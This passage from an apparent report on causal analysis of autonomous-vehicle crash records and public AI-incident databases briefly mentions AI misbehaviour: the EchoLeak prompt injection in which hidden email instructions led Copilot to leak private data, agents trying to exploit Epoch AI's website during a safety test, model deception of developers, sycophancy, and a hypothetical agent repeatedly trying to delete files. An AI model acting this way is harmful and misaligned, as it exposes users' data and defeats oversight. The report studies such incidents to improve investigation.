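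Each report has fields for the vehicle, the month, the road, what the car hit and a written narrative. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can ask the agency to keep three otherwise public fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These fields are the most likely to reveal something about the driving software. Nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read had redactions, and some were entirely blank. Redactions also limit what the public can learn about Tesla's driver-assistance crashes, including the three further deaths that *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November.

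NHTSA doesn't collect the number of vehicles or the miles they drive. When commenters asked for mileage in 2026, the agency replied that the order is an early-warning system and isn't designed for comparing companies. The agency can demand mileage during an investigation, but outside researchers can't.

### California's reports

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions. For most of that time, any amount of damage was enough to require a report. *AVOID* (2023), a dataset that draws on these reports, has fields for the manufacturer, whether the car was driving itself, how each vehicle was moving, the weather, the lighting and the type of collision, along with a narrative.

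The state also collected disengagement reports, which covered each time a test car left autonomous mode, whether the software disengaged or the driver took over. Companies reported their test miles and described the cause of each disengagement in their own words. The last full year of reports covered more than 9 million miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* (2026).

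Researchers have often treated these descriptions as data on causes. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) used a language model to extract causes and effects from seven years of reports. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used the reports to list causal factors. Both depend on what the companies chose to write. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 41 disengagements that were part of a crash and found none attributed to the car's hardware, software or perception. That could mean the technology was never at fault, or that companies tended to describe the other driver's mistake rather than their own car's response to it.

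California dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) summarises the new rules. Companies now report system failures that made a human take over, driverless cars that got stuck, braking events during testing, and miles driven. Collision reports now follow the federal rules.

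California DMV's *Vehicle Miles Traveled Reporting Template* (2025) has columns only for the permit type, the vehicle's identification number, the dates and the mileage. Nobody can use the new mileage data to work out how many miles a software version drove downtown, at night or in the rain, so the data don't fill the largest gap in the federal file.

### Graphs learned from crashes

A Bayesian network looks like a causal graph with probabilities attached, but its arrows aren't necessarily causal. *Modeling Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2022) fitted one to 333 California crashes from 2017 to 2021, with three outcomes: which vehicle was at fault, the type of collision, and whether anyone was hurt. *A comparative study of collision types between automated and conventional vehicles* (Novat, Kidando and colleagues, 2023) compared 127 crashes of automated cars with 865 nearby crashes of ordinary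 cars. The automated cars' crashes were 43% more likely to be rear-end collisions.

That figure describes the mix of crashes, not the risk of having one. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymo cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers, though this estimate is based on only 13 such crashes. A car that avoids most other kinds of collision will have a high share of rear-end crashes even if it is rear-ended less often than average.

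Most of the possible arrows in these networks have little to do with the driving software. An arrow from lighting or weather to injury concerns the surroundings, and an arrow from the other vehicle's movement to the type of collision concerns the other driver. The self-driving car's movement shows what the software did but not why. The remaining variables are the manufacturer and the driving mode, and the driving mode is easy to misread.

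Wiacek's counts show how. They cover rear-end crashes and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way:

| Who was driving at impact | Crashes | Self-driving car hit the other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Software, with no safety driver | 504 | 14 (3%) |
| Software, with a safety driver aboard | 186 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Safety driver, who had just taken over | 45 | 14 (31%) |

An algorithm would find a strong link between human control and hitting other cars, probably because safety drivers took over when their car was already about to hit something. The danger just before the takeover would then be a confounder, and the file has no column for it.

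Other studies have more data but are less relevant to why AI systems fail. *Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (2022) used a national sample of about 150,000 police-reported crashes to design tests for self-driving cars. The arrows in its graph mostly describe how human drivers crash.

Simulations allow a proper check of causal findings. *ACAV* (2024) describes a program that analyses recordings of simulated crashes by Apollo, an open-source driving system. The program's developers injected faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes. The program correctly identified the causal events in 96% of the crashes triggered by errors in predicting other vehicles' movements and in 86% of those triggered by errors in planning the car's own path. These findings do concern the driving software, but the program needs a detailed recording of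 each crash, which the public files don't include. Natural faults may also be harder to identify than injected ones, as they were for AI agents.

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) comes closer to causal discovery. It learned a separate graph for each of 200 simulated scenarios, then tested whether each graph matched the independences in the data. A graph in the right equivalence class can pass this test even if some arrows point the wrong way. In one of the paper's examples, another simulated vehicle caused the crash, so that graph wouldn't help anyone fix the driving software.

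### Confounding by area

Suppose a company has two versions of its driving software. It mostly uses version 1 in the suburbs and version 2 downtown, where crashes are more common. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Suburbs | Downtown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 8 crashes in 8 million miles (1.0 per million) | 10 in 2 million (5.0) | 18 in 10 million (1.8) |
| Version 2 | 1 crash in 2 million miles (0.5 per million) | 32 in 8 million (4.0) | 33 in 10 million (3.3) |

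Version 2 has the lower crash rate in each area, but its overall rate is almost twice as high because it does most of the difficult driving. Area is a confounder because it affects both which version is driving and how likely a crash is. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

To compare the versions fairly, we can work out what would happen if both drove the same mix of miles. The formula is

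$$\text{rate}(do(\text{version}=v))=\sum_{a}P(a)\,\text{rate}(v,a),$$

where $a$ is the area and $P(a)$ is its share of all miles. Each area has 10 million of the 20 million miles, so each gets a weight of one half. Version 1's adjusted rate is (1.0 + 5.0)/2 = 3.0 per million miles, and version 2's is (0.5 + 4.0)/2 = 2.25.

A file of crashes alone contains only the numbers 8, 10, 1 and 32. They are equally compatible with a different set of miles:

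| | Suburbs | Downtown |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 8 crashes in 8 million miles (1.0 per million) | 10 in 10 million (1.0) |
| Version 2 | 1 crash in 0.5 million miles (2.0 per million) | 32 in 16 million (2.0) |

In this second case, version 2 is twice as dangerous everywhere. The crash file is identical in both cases, so no algorithm given only that file can distinguish them. Knowing which area each crash happened in doesn't help without the miles driven there.

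A discovery algorithm would still find a very strong association in the file between version 2 and downtown, with an odds ratio of (8 × 32)/(10 × 1) = 25.6. With the first set of miles, a factor of 16 comes from where the company sent each version. The remaining factor of 1.6 arises because version 2 halves the crash rate in the suburbs but cuts it by only a fifth downtown. An engineer who saw an arrow between version and area might conclude that version 2 has trouble downtown, when the association arises mostly because the company sent version 2 there more often.

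Recording the miles for each version in each area solves this problem, but the counts also have to be large enough. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would produce an overall gap as large as 18 against 33 only about one time in 20, so the misleading comparison looks fairly convincing. Chance could easily produce the gaps within each area. The company would need about ten times as many miles, at the same crash rates, before either of those gaps was reasonably good evidence that version 2 is safer.

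Whether to adjust also depends on the question. If the company sends version 2 downtown because only version 2 can handle downtown streets, releasing it will raise the fleet's crashes per mile. The unadjusted rate is the right one for predicting the number of crashes, but the adjusted rate is better for deciding which version drives more safely.

### What mileage by city can settle

Waymo voluntarily publishes the miles its driverless cars cover in each city, and its crash list includes the federal report numbers, as Waymo (2025) describes in the release notes for its safety data. Teoh and colleagues used its mileage for 2021 to 2024 to compare crashes per million miles, leaving out freeways. For Waymo they counted crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, and for human drivers those that the police had recorded:

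| City | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| Total | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's total rate is 68% lower. Could this be the result of driving in easier cities? The published rates and crash counts imply that Waymo drove about 28 million miles in Phoenix, 16 million in San Francisco, 5 million in Los Angeles and half a million in Austin. If human drivers had divided their miles between the cities in the same way, their rate would have been about 3.8, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower. The mix of cities therefore explains almost none of the gap. (Austin's rate rests on two crashes.)

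Differences within a city are harder to rule out. Roads with limits of 25 mph or less account for 48% of Waymo's crashes but 8% of the human drivers', and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers'. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, which are probably safer, and more at night, which is probably more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data broken down by speed limit or lighting, so they couldn't adjust for either.

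Comparisons with other companies are much weaker because only Waymo published enough mileage data. Among driverless crashes serious enough to report, 29% of Cruise's were side-on collisions, compared with 17% of Waymo's. Cruise's software may have been worse at junctions, but the streets could also explain the difference, since 78% of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco, compared with 39% of Waymo's.

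### From crash reports to a software fault

Crash reports can still lead investigators to a fault. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the self-driving car company Avride after identifying 16 crashes. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because older versions of their software could change lanes or merge without yielding. Sixteen crashes are far too few for causal discovery, but they were similar enough for people to notice a pattern and ask the company about it.

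Crash data leaves out failures that don't cause a collision. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and Waymo reported no collisions. The company issued a software fix and said every car had it by November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

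The continuing incidents show that the fix was incomplete, but not that it was useless. If 40 incidents happened before the fix and 60 after, but the growing fleet met three times as many stopped buses in the second period, the rate per bus would have halved. To find out how much the fix helped, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met, including those they stopped for.

### The Tempe and Cruise investigations

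In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time it reclassified her, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also designed the software to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

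The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's setup disabled it while the car was driving itself. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Like the replays of failed agent runs, these simulations are much stronger evidence about a single failure than a pattern in a database.

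The board nevertheless named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely reviewed recordings of drivers at work.

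In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired a law firm and an engineering firm to investigate, and published their reports in January 2024. The engineers found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after one. The software had also failed to detect that she was under the car, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras.

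The lawyers examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Employees had shown officials a video of the crash without pointing out the dragging, and connection problems had sometimes interrupted the video. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Cruise paid for the investigation, but the findings were damaging to the company, which makes them more credible.

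Many of these causes have no column in the official data:

| Cause | Closest federal field |
|---|---|
| Uber's software disregarded the pedestrian's earlier positions | Software version, which companies can redact |
| Uber disabled the built-in emergency braking | None |
| Uber's safety driver was looking at a phone | Type of operator, but not their attention |
| Uber used one person per car and supervised them poorly | None |
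| Cruise's software misjudged the impact and pulled over | Narrative, which companies can redact |
| Cruise was not open with regulators | None |

The accuracy of the narrative field also depends on the company's honesty. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the General Order left out that its car had dragged a woman whom a human driver had hit first. An algorithm or a person working from those reports would have attributed the crash to the human driver and missed the software failure that followed.

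Adding columns for supervision and company conduct would help investigators but probably not causal discovery. These conditions vary mainly between companies, and Waymo, Cruise and Zoox account for 682 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed. An algorithm used to estimate the effect of a company's safety culture would have hundreds of rows but effectively only about three companies to compare.

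## Public databases of AI incidents

Public incident databases cover all kinds of AI systems, from chatbots and face recognition to delivery robots and the tools used for deepfake scams, whereas crash reports cover only one kind. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors collect published accounts of events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that finds such events by scanning the news. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the incidents in the AIID and collects none of its own.

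Nobody appears to have published a causal discovery analysis of any of these databases. In their survey of the field, Sidhu and colleagues describe researchers who reconstruct single incidents and others who count recurring harms, but none who learned a causal graph. Producing a graph would be easy, since the AIID is free to download and an algorithm will return one for almost any table, but it would be hard to work out what the arrows mean.

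### Reports, incidents and news coverage

A report is one published account, and an incident is the event it describes. For example, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital, which the AIID records as a single incident with more than one report. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of the database with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, an average of nearly five reports each. An algorithm run on reports would treat one heavily covered event as many separate failures, so each row of its data has to be an incident.

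The AI Incident Database had over 5,000 reports in January 2026. By mid-November, the highest incident number on its front page had reached 1828, though the total count of incidents may be slightly lower. The OECD monitor listed more than 17,000 events in September 2026, including hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. One OECD entry is about the signing of a contract to use AI to find mines, so it contains no failure to explain.

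Incidents also vary widely in size, though each is one row in the data. In Incident 1477, scammers used an AI-generated picture of a Florida couple's missing puppy to ask for a vet's fee. In Incident 1824, a fraud ring allegedly used voice-changing software to cheat more than 20,000 people. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one per family, and the two choices could produce very different causal graphs.

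The AIID relies on media reports, so it probably misses many incidents, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. These gaps can mislead causal discovery because journalists choose what is newsworthy, so the missing incidents aren't a random sample. Suppose a famous company and an obscure one each have 1,000 incidents, of which 100 are severe. Journalists cover every severe incident, 20% of the famous company's mild ones and 2% of the obscure company's. The database then contains 280 incidents from the famous company, 36% of them severe, and 118 from the obscure one, 85% of them severe. An algorithm would find a strong link between company and severity, even though 10% of each company's incidents were actually severe.

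Editors' interests also affect which incidents a database contains. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July. After noticing reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, and 14 of those are among the 25 that Atherton grouped as political influence. An algorithm given each incident's country and type of harm would link Kosovo to political deepfakes because of one editor's research project. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occur. The previous batch, of 109 incidents, also reflects Atherton's searches of Balkan news.

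Trends are also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the AIID, while the OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, and neither figure shows whether the failure rate per use of AI systems has risen or fallen.

### Causes that outsiders infer

The AIID hosts several labelling schemes, of which Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) comes closest to recording root causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents GMF, which was designed for incidents whose exact causes outsiders seldom know. Annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and what technical failure led to the harm, and can attach the passages and reasoning behind each label. They mark each label "known" or "potential". According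 to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known failure almost certainly contributed to the incident and a potential one probably did. About half of the labels on the first 41 incidents were marked "potential".

Suppose an annotator is labelling the incident in which Facebook produced an offensive translation for the Thai king's birthday. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the system's goal, translation, from the news report.
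2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and use their labels and expert knowledge to infer the method, perhaps a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models).
3. Look up earlier incidents with the same method as well, and infer the cause of the failure in the same way.

The label for the cause, F, is therefore a judgment based on five things:

$$F=f(I,\,G,\,M,\,F_H,\,T),$$

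where I is the news report, G the goal, M the method, $F_H$ the causes that annotators gave to earlier incidents, and T what experts believe about such systems. This is a sensible way to make an informed guess. But if experts believe that face recognition usually fails because of unrepresentative data, that belief will influence the labels, and an algorithm will then find an arrow from face recognition to unrepresentative data. The belief may well be right, but the arrow isn't independent evidence for it.

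Copying labels from earlier incidents can create a pattern even if the annotators have no theory. Suppose they know nothing about the causes of new incidents and give each one the label of a randomly chosen earlier incident in which the AI system had the same goal. They start with two face-recognition incidents, one labelled "distributional bias" and the other "limited dataset". This process is a Pólya urn. In the long run, the share of face-recognition incidents labelled "distributional bias" is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

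Suppose the annotators do the same for chatbots. With 100 new incidents for each goal, a standard test would find a statistically significant difference between the two groups nearly four times in five. PC would then keep a line between goal and cause, although the 200 new labels contain no information about why anything failed. Real annotators also read the reports, so the effect should be much weaker, but some of it will remain wherever a report has few technical details.

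An analyst who used only the "known" labels would still be relying on outsiders' judgments, which can be too vague to guide a repair. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a Korean chatbot insulted minority groups, and the AIID lists the cause as "distributional bias". With more information, an investigator might find a more specific cause, such as instructions that led the people rating the chatbot's answers to give biased feedback.

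Few incidents have these labels. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels when the database had more than 750, and the database has since more than doubled in size. In July 2026, the most common known cause, "generalization failure" (roughly, a model doing badly on cases unlike its training data), applied to only 68 incidents. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the AIID's labelling schemes covers the whole database.

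Many incidents also don't fit a scheme for classifying technical failures. Of the 148 that Atherton describes, 64 involve scams, political influence or sexual imagery, and in most of these the AI did what its user wanted. If someone used a working voice-cloning program to defraud a parent, for example, it makes little sense to ask why the system failed.

### Language models as annotators

MIT's tracker has much better coverage because a language model assigns the labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes running an early version on the full AIID. The tracker's causal labels record whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the cause arose before or after deployment, but not which component or decision failed.

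A graph learned from these labels would contain some arrows that follow from how the labels are defined. One of the tracker's risk categories is "malicious actors", and malicious harm is intentional, so the algorithm would find a very strong link between risk category and intent. The labelling procedure can also add false links, because in the version Mylius describes, one request to the model produces the incident's summary, risk category and causal labels. If the model mistakes an accident for an attack, it will probably get both the category and the intent wrong, and the mistake acts as a confounder.

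Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and Mylius advised treating any trends as illustrative. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight newer and older models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. On the causal labels, every model matched the reviewers' joint decision more often than the reviewers had matched each other. The models can evidently read a news report about as well as an expert, but the reviewers had only the same reports, so the comparison doesn't show whether an expert could find an incident's cause from them.

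For each incident, MIT's tracker also lists possible causes suggested by the model. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) had earlier proposed a more structured version, in which a language model reads incident reports and infers potential causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe Mylius's method as fault-tree analysis. A fault tree starts with the failure and works down through the events that could have led to it, joined by "and" where all are necessary and by "or" where any one is enough.

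A tree for the warehouse incident might begin like this (the branches are invented):

- Workers inhaled the repellent because a can burst **and** people were working nearby.
- The can burst because the robot dropped it **or** the robot gripped it too hard.

This tree has two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that would produce the failure. One is a dropped can with people nearby, and the other is a crushed can with people nearby. A news report that says only that a machine punctured the can is consistent with both. The tree is still useful because it shows that an investigator should next check the record of the robot's grip.

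In a four-week course project, Mylius suggests combining the causes from many past incidents to help decide which risks to reduce first, while taking the method's shortcomings into account. The main shortcoming for this purpose is that the totals would show how often a model lists a cause as plausible. If it lists poor training data for 60% of incidents, poor data could be common, or people could often write about it.

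*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) gives a rigorous way to work out which events in a fault tree caused a particular failure, once the tree and the facts are known. It applies Halpern and Pearl's theory, the same one that handles the two children throwing rocks at a window. Because the method takes the tree as given, it can't correct one that a language model got wrong.

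### Evidence for testing a suspected cause

Ezell and colleagues set out which records would separate one explanation from another when an AI agent causes harm. They divide the possible factors into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, and contextual factors from the task and surroundings. Together these lead to cognitive errors, which are the mistakes visible in the agent's behaviour just before the harm. (The term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.)

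| Kind of factor | Examples | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning method, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | Standing instructions, logs from the surrounding software, change logs |
| Contextual | An unclear task, a broken tool, a web page with malicious instructions | User prompts, material the agent read, each tool's version, state and errors |
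| Cognitive | Overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, carrying out an action incorrectly | The model's written reasoning, replies and actions |

They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private data without the user doing anything. The public facts suggest one factor of each kind: Copilot's software failed to filter the email, the email was in an inbox that Copilot could read, and the model followed the instructions. But those facts don't show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might help settle this, though it isn't always reliable.

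The three kinds can overlap. For example, a badly chosen training reward is part of the system, but it also defines the agent's task. The overlap is fine for an investigator looking for places to intervene. For causal discovery, it would be better to record the underlying facts, such as which reward the developers used, rather than the categories.

Investigators may also need to rerun the system, but public accounts can omit even its version. Incident 1828 concerns AI agents that tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI during a safety test. Epoch named no model or developer because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. That was responsible, but readers can't tell from its account which system to rerun.

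### What would make the records usable

Complete logs of every incident would still leave out the uneventful cases. Developers wouldn't have to share all of those, because a random sample is enough. Suppose that a service handles ten million requests and 100 of them lead to incidents. (These numbers are invented.) The developer supplies records of the 100 incidents and of 1,000 randomly chosen requests without one:

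| | Agent used a web browser | Agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 60 | 40 |
| Sampled uneventful requests | 200 | 800 |

The odds ratio is (60 × 800)/(40 × 200) = 6. In the full records, two million requests with a browser would have led to 60 incidents and eight million without one to 40, so the rate per request is also 6 times higher with a browser. The sample gives the same ratio with 1,100 records instead of ten million. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. It doesn't show that browsing causes incidents, since users may need a browser for harder tasks, but it lets a discovery algorithm compare incidents with ordinary requests. As with the bed falls, the records have to describe conditions in both groups, not only suspected causes.

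The databases could also record the basis for each reported cause. A guess from a news story, a company's statement, a log and a rerun that reproduces the failure are very different kinds of evidence. If enough incidents had both an outsider's guess and a properly tested cause, researchers could measure how often the guesses are right.

Recorded causes would also need updating. In November 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. In a notice that the AIID reproduces as part of Incident 1825, the city said the cause was unknown and promised to announce it later. Anyone who labels the cause of such an incident early is guessing at something investigators may soon find out.

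### What reporting rules ask about causes

Governments can demand records that journalists never see. Sidhu and colleagues compare several rules and proposals, including the European Commission's template for serious incidents, California's frontier AI law (SB 53), and the OECD's common reporting framework, which is meant as a global benchmark.

| | EU template | OECD framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
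| Questions about causes | What went wrong and the likely cause, with definite root causes in the final report | Whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor; misuse, overreliance or human error; failures in the data, model or system | None |
| Events without harm | Not included | Hazards, as a separate category | Some cases where a model deceives its developer |

SB 53 requires a report to give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. These details are enough to alert the state but not to explain a failure. The OECD's categories would be the easiest to turn into columns, but a company has to choose among them before anyone has finished investigating. The EU's open questions avoid this problem, though Sidhu and colleagues warn that the answers may be uninformative unless an investigation follows.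 According to Ezell and colleagues, a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models went further and called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

Few companies have to report incidents under the EU's AI Act yet. Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for those systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, Article 73 will probably produce few reports. A separate duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

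### Mandatory reports and near misses

*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the AIID's founders expected companies and governments to contribute their own records voluntarily, but that eight years later this hasn't happened as they had hoped. McGregor, who started the database, mainly blames legal liability. If a product hurts someone, that person's lawyers would want to find the company's frank account of why. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, but they have good reason not to call these incidents or record their causes.

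A legal duty to report would bring in incidents that the news doesn't cover, but companies would still fear being sued. If a company's answer to "What is the likely cause?" can be used in court, its lawyers will make it as vague as the law allows. The section of the report on causes probably needs legal protection like that given to voluntary aviation reports, with courts still able to obtain the underlying logs.

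Mandatory reporting of only the most serious harms would produce few cases. These deserve individual investigations, but causal discovery needs many more cases, which is one argument for including near misses. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to make near-miss reporting mandatory, and note that AI has no widely used system for tracking near misses.

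Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer's files 500 times, and a confirmation step stops it in 480 cases. Comparing these near misses with the other 20 cases could show why the safeguard sometimes fails. But to learn why the agent tries to delete files, the developer would again need a sample of ordinary requests.

The burden of reporting near misses depends on how they are recorded. If a service handles five million requests a day and blocks one dangerous action per 100,000 requests, it has 50 near misses a day, too many for anyone to write a useful account of each or for regulators to read them all. But software can record the version, tool, type of task and outcome automatically, and the developer can report the totals. Defining a near miss as an action that a safeguard blocked would also be more consistent than asking employees what nearly went wrong, though it would miss any danger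 that no safeguard was designed to detect.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the most informative records are often people's conversations. Even when names are removed, attackers can sometimes work out who the people were. Deleting logs quickly protects users but can destroy the evidence. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation needs them. The initial period would be longer for agents that do riskier work, such as handling money. Published reports would contain redacted logs, and only investigators would see the rest.

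The same arrangement would protect commercial secrets, but outside researchers would then have to trust an analysis they can't repeat. A regulator could reduce this problem by running their analysis programs on the confidential records and publishing the results. Some evidence will be missing whatever the rules are. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs can be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed, and that even developers may not know how a customer changed the system.

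McGregor thinks governments should start with security incidents, because they already collect reports of software vulnerabilities and companies object less to this. This is probably the quickest way to get an official database, but attacks would dominate it, and it would leave out failures that involved no attacker, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o release.

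## Learned graphs compared with expert judgment

When incident records are sparse, the usual alternative to an algorithm is an expert who knows the system. *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support in Lung Cancer Care* (Sesen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2013) compared the two using the records of 117,426 lung-cancer patients in England. Each record had 13 variables: eleven about the patient and the tumour, one for the treatment, and one for whether the patient was alive a year later.

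Clinicians drew one graph by marking which variables directly influence which others. Several algorithms learned graphs from the data alone. A program called CaMML could do the same or combine the data with expert knowledge, such as the fact that diagnosis comes before treatment. Sesen and colleagues estimated each graph's probabilities from nine tenths of the records and predicted one-year survival for the remaining patients. They repeated this with a different tenth held out each time, until they had made one prediction per graph for every patient.

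Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen survivor better odds of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Method | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' graph | 0.749 | 68.3% |
| CaMML, data only | 0.806 | 73.1% |
| CaMML with the order of events | 0.806 | 74.3% |
| CaMML with the clinicians' views on pairs of variables | 0.805 | 74.3% |
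| Tree-augmented naive Bayes | 0.810 | 76.9% |
| Logistic regression, no graph | 0.812 | 77.0% |

The clinicians' graph was the least accurate at predicting whether patients would survive a year. Only 33% did, so always predicting death would have been right about 67% of the time, almost as often as the clinicians' graph.

Their arrows may still have been right, because a correct graph can predict worse than a simpler wrong one when there is too little data. They drew many arrows into survival, so the graph needs a separate probability for every combination of causes. Age, general fitness, stage, tumour type and treatment alone have about 26,000 combinations, which leaves four or five patients for each.

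Missing entries also gave the algorithms an advantage. About a third of the data was missing, and Sesen and colleagues found that they could predict survival with 72% accuracy just from which entries were blank. Perhaps some patients were too ill to be tested. In that case, a blank entry would help predict survival without affecting it, so a clinician asked about direct influences would have no reason to draw an arrow from one to the other.

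The graph that fitted the data best came from tree-augmented naive Bayes, a prediction method designed to draw an arrow from the outcome to every other variable. If the arrows are read as causes, surviving for a year affects the patient's age, which is impossible.

Sesen and colleagues also used the CaMML graph with the order of events to choose the treatment that would maximise each patient's survival. The chosen treatment was surgery for almost everyone, and it exactly matched the recorded treatment for only 29% of 4,020 patients. Surgeons operate on patients who are fit enough, but the database doesn't record fitness for surgery, so surgery looks better than it is. Neither the survival predictions nor the graph's plausibility to clinicians would have revealed this confounder.

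### A comparison with known answers

Injected faults give a fairer test, because the true root cause doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRCA*, ran several methods on the second release of RCAEval. CIRCA used its usual graph from engineering rules, while PC learned one. These are the shares of failures for which each method's first suspect was the right service:

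| Application | CIRCA, graph from rules | PC with PageRank, learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique | 27% | 17% |
| Sock Shop | 86% | 20% |
| Train Ticket | 64% | 3% |

CIRCA also ranks suspected causes differently, so the graph may not explain the whole gap. Liang and colleagues came closer to isolating the graph's effect in a test on 59 real failures at China Unicom, a telecoms company. They used PageRank to rank the services with both graphs. The right service was in the top three for 31% of failures with CIRCA's graph and 15% with PC's. But the "right" service was the one the company's engineers had named, so the comparison depends on their diagnoses being correct.

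### Hospital root cause investigations

Hospitals have relied on such diagnoses for decades. After a serious incident, a team interviews staff, reads the records and recommends changes. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, argue that these investigations have consistently achieved less than they should. Local staff, rather than professional investigators, usually carry them out, and have 60 days in the UK or 45 in the US to finish. They may stop at a cause that suits everyone, and leave out causes that the hospital can't fix.

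Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation. Investigators blamed a failed double check and having two lenses in the room. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later, another surgeon there chose and implanted the wrong lens.

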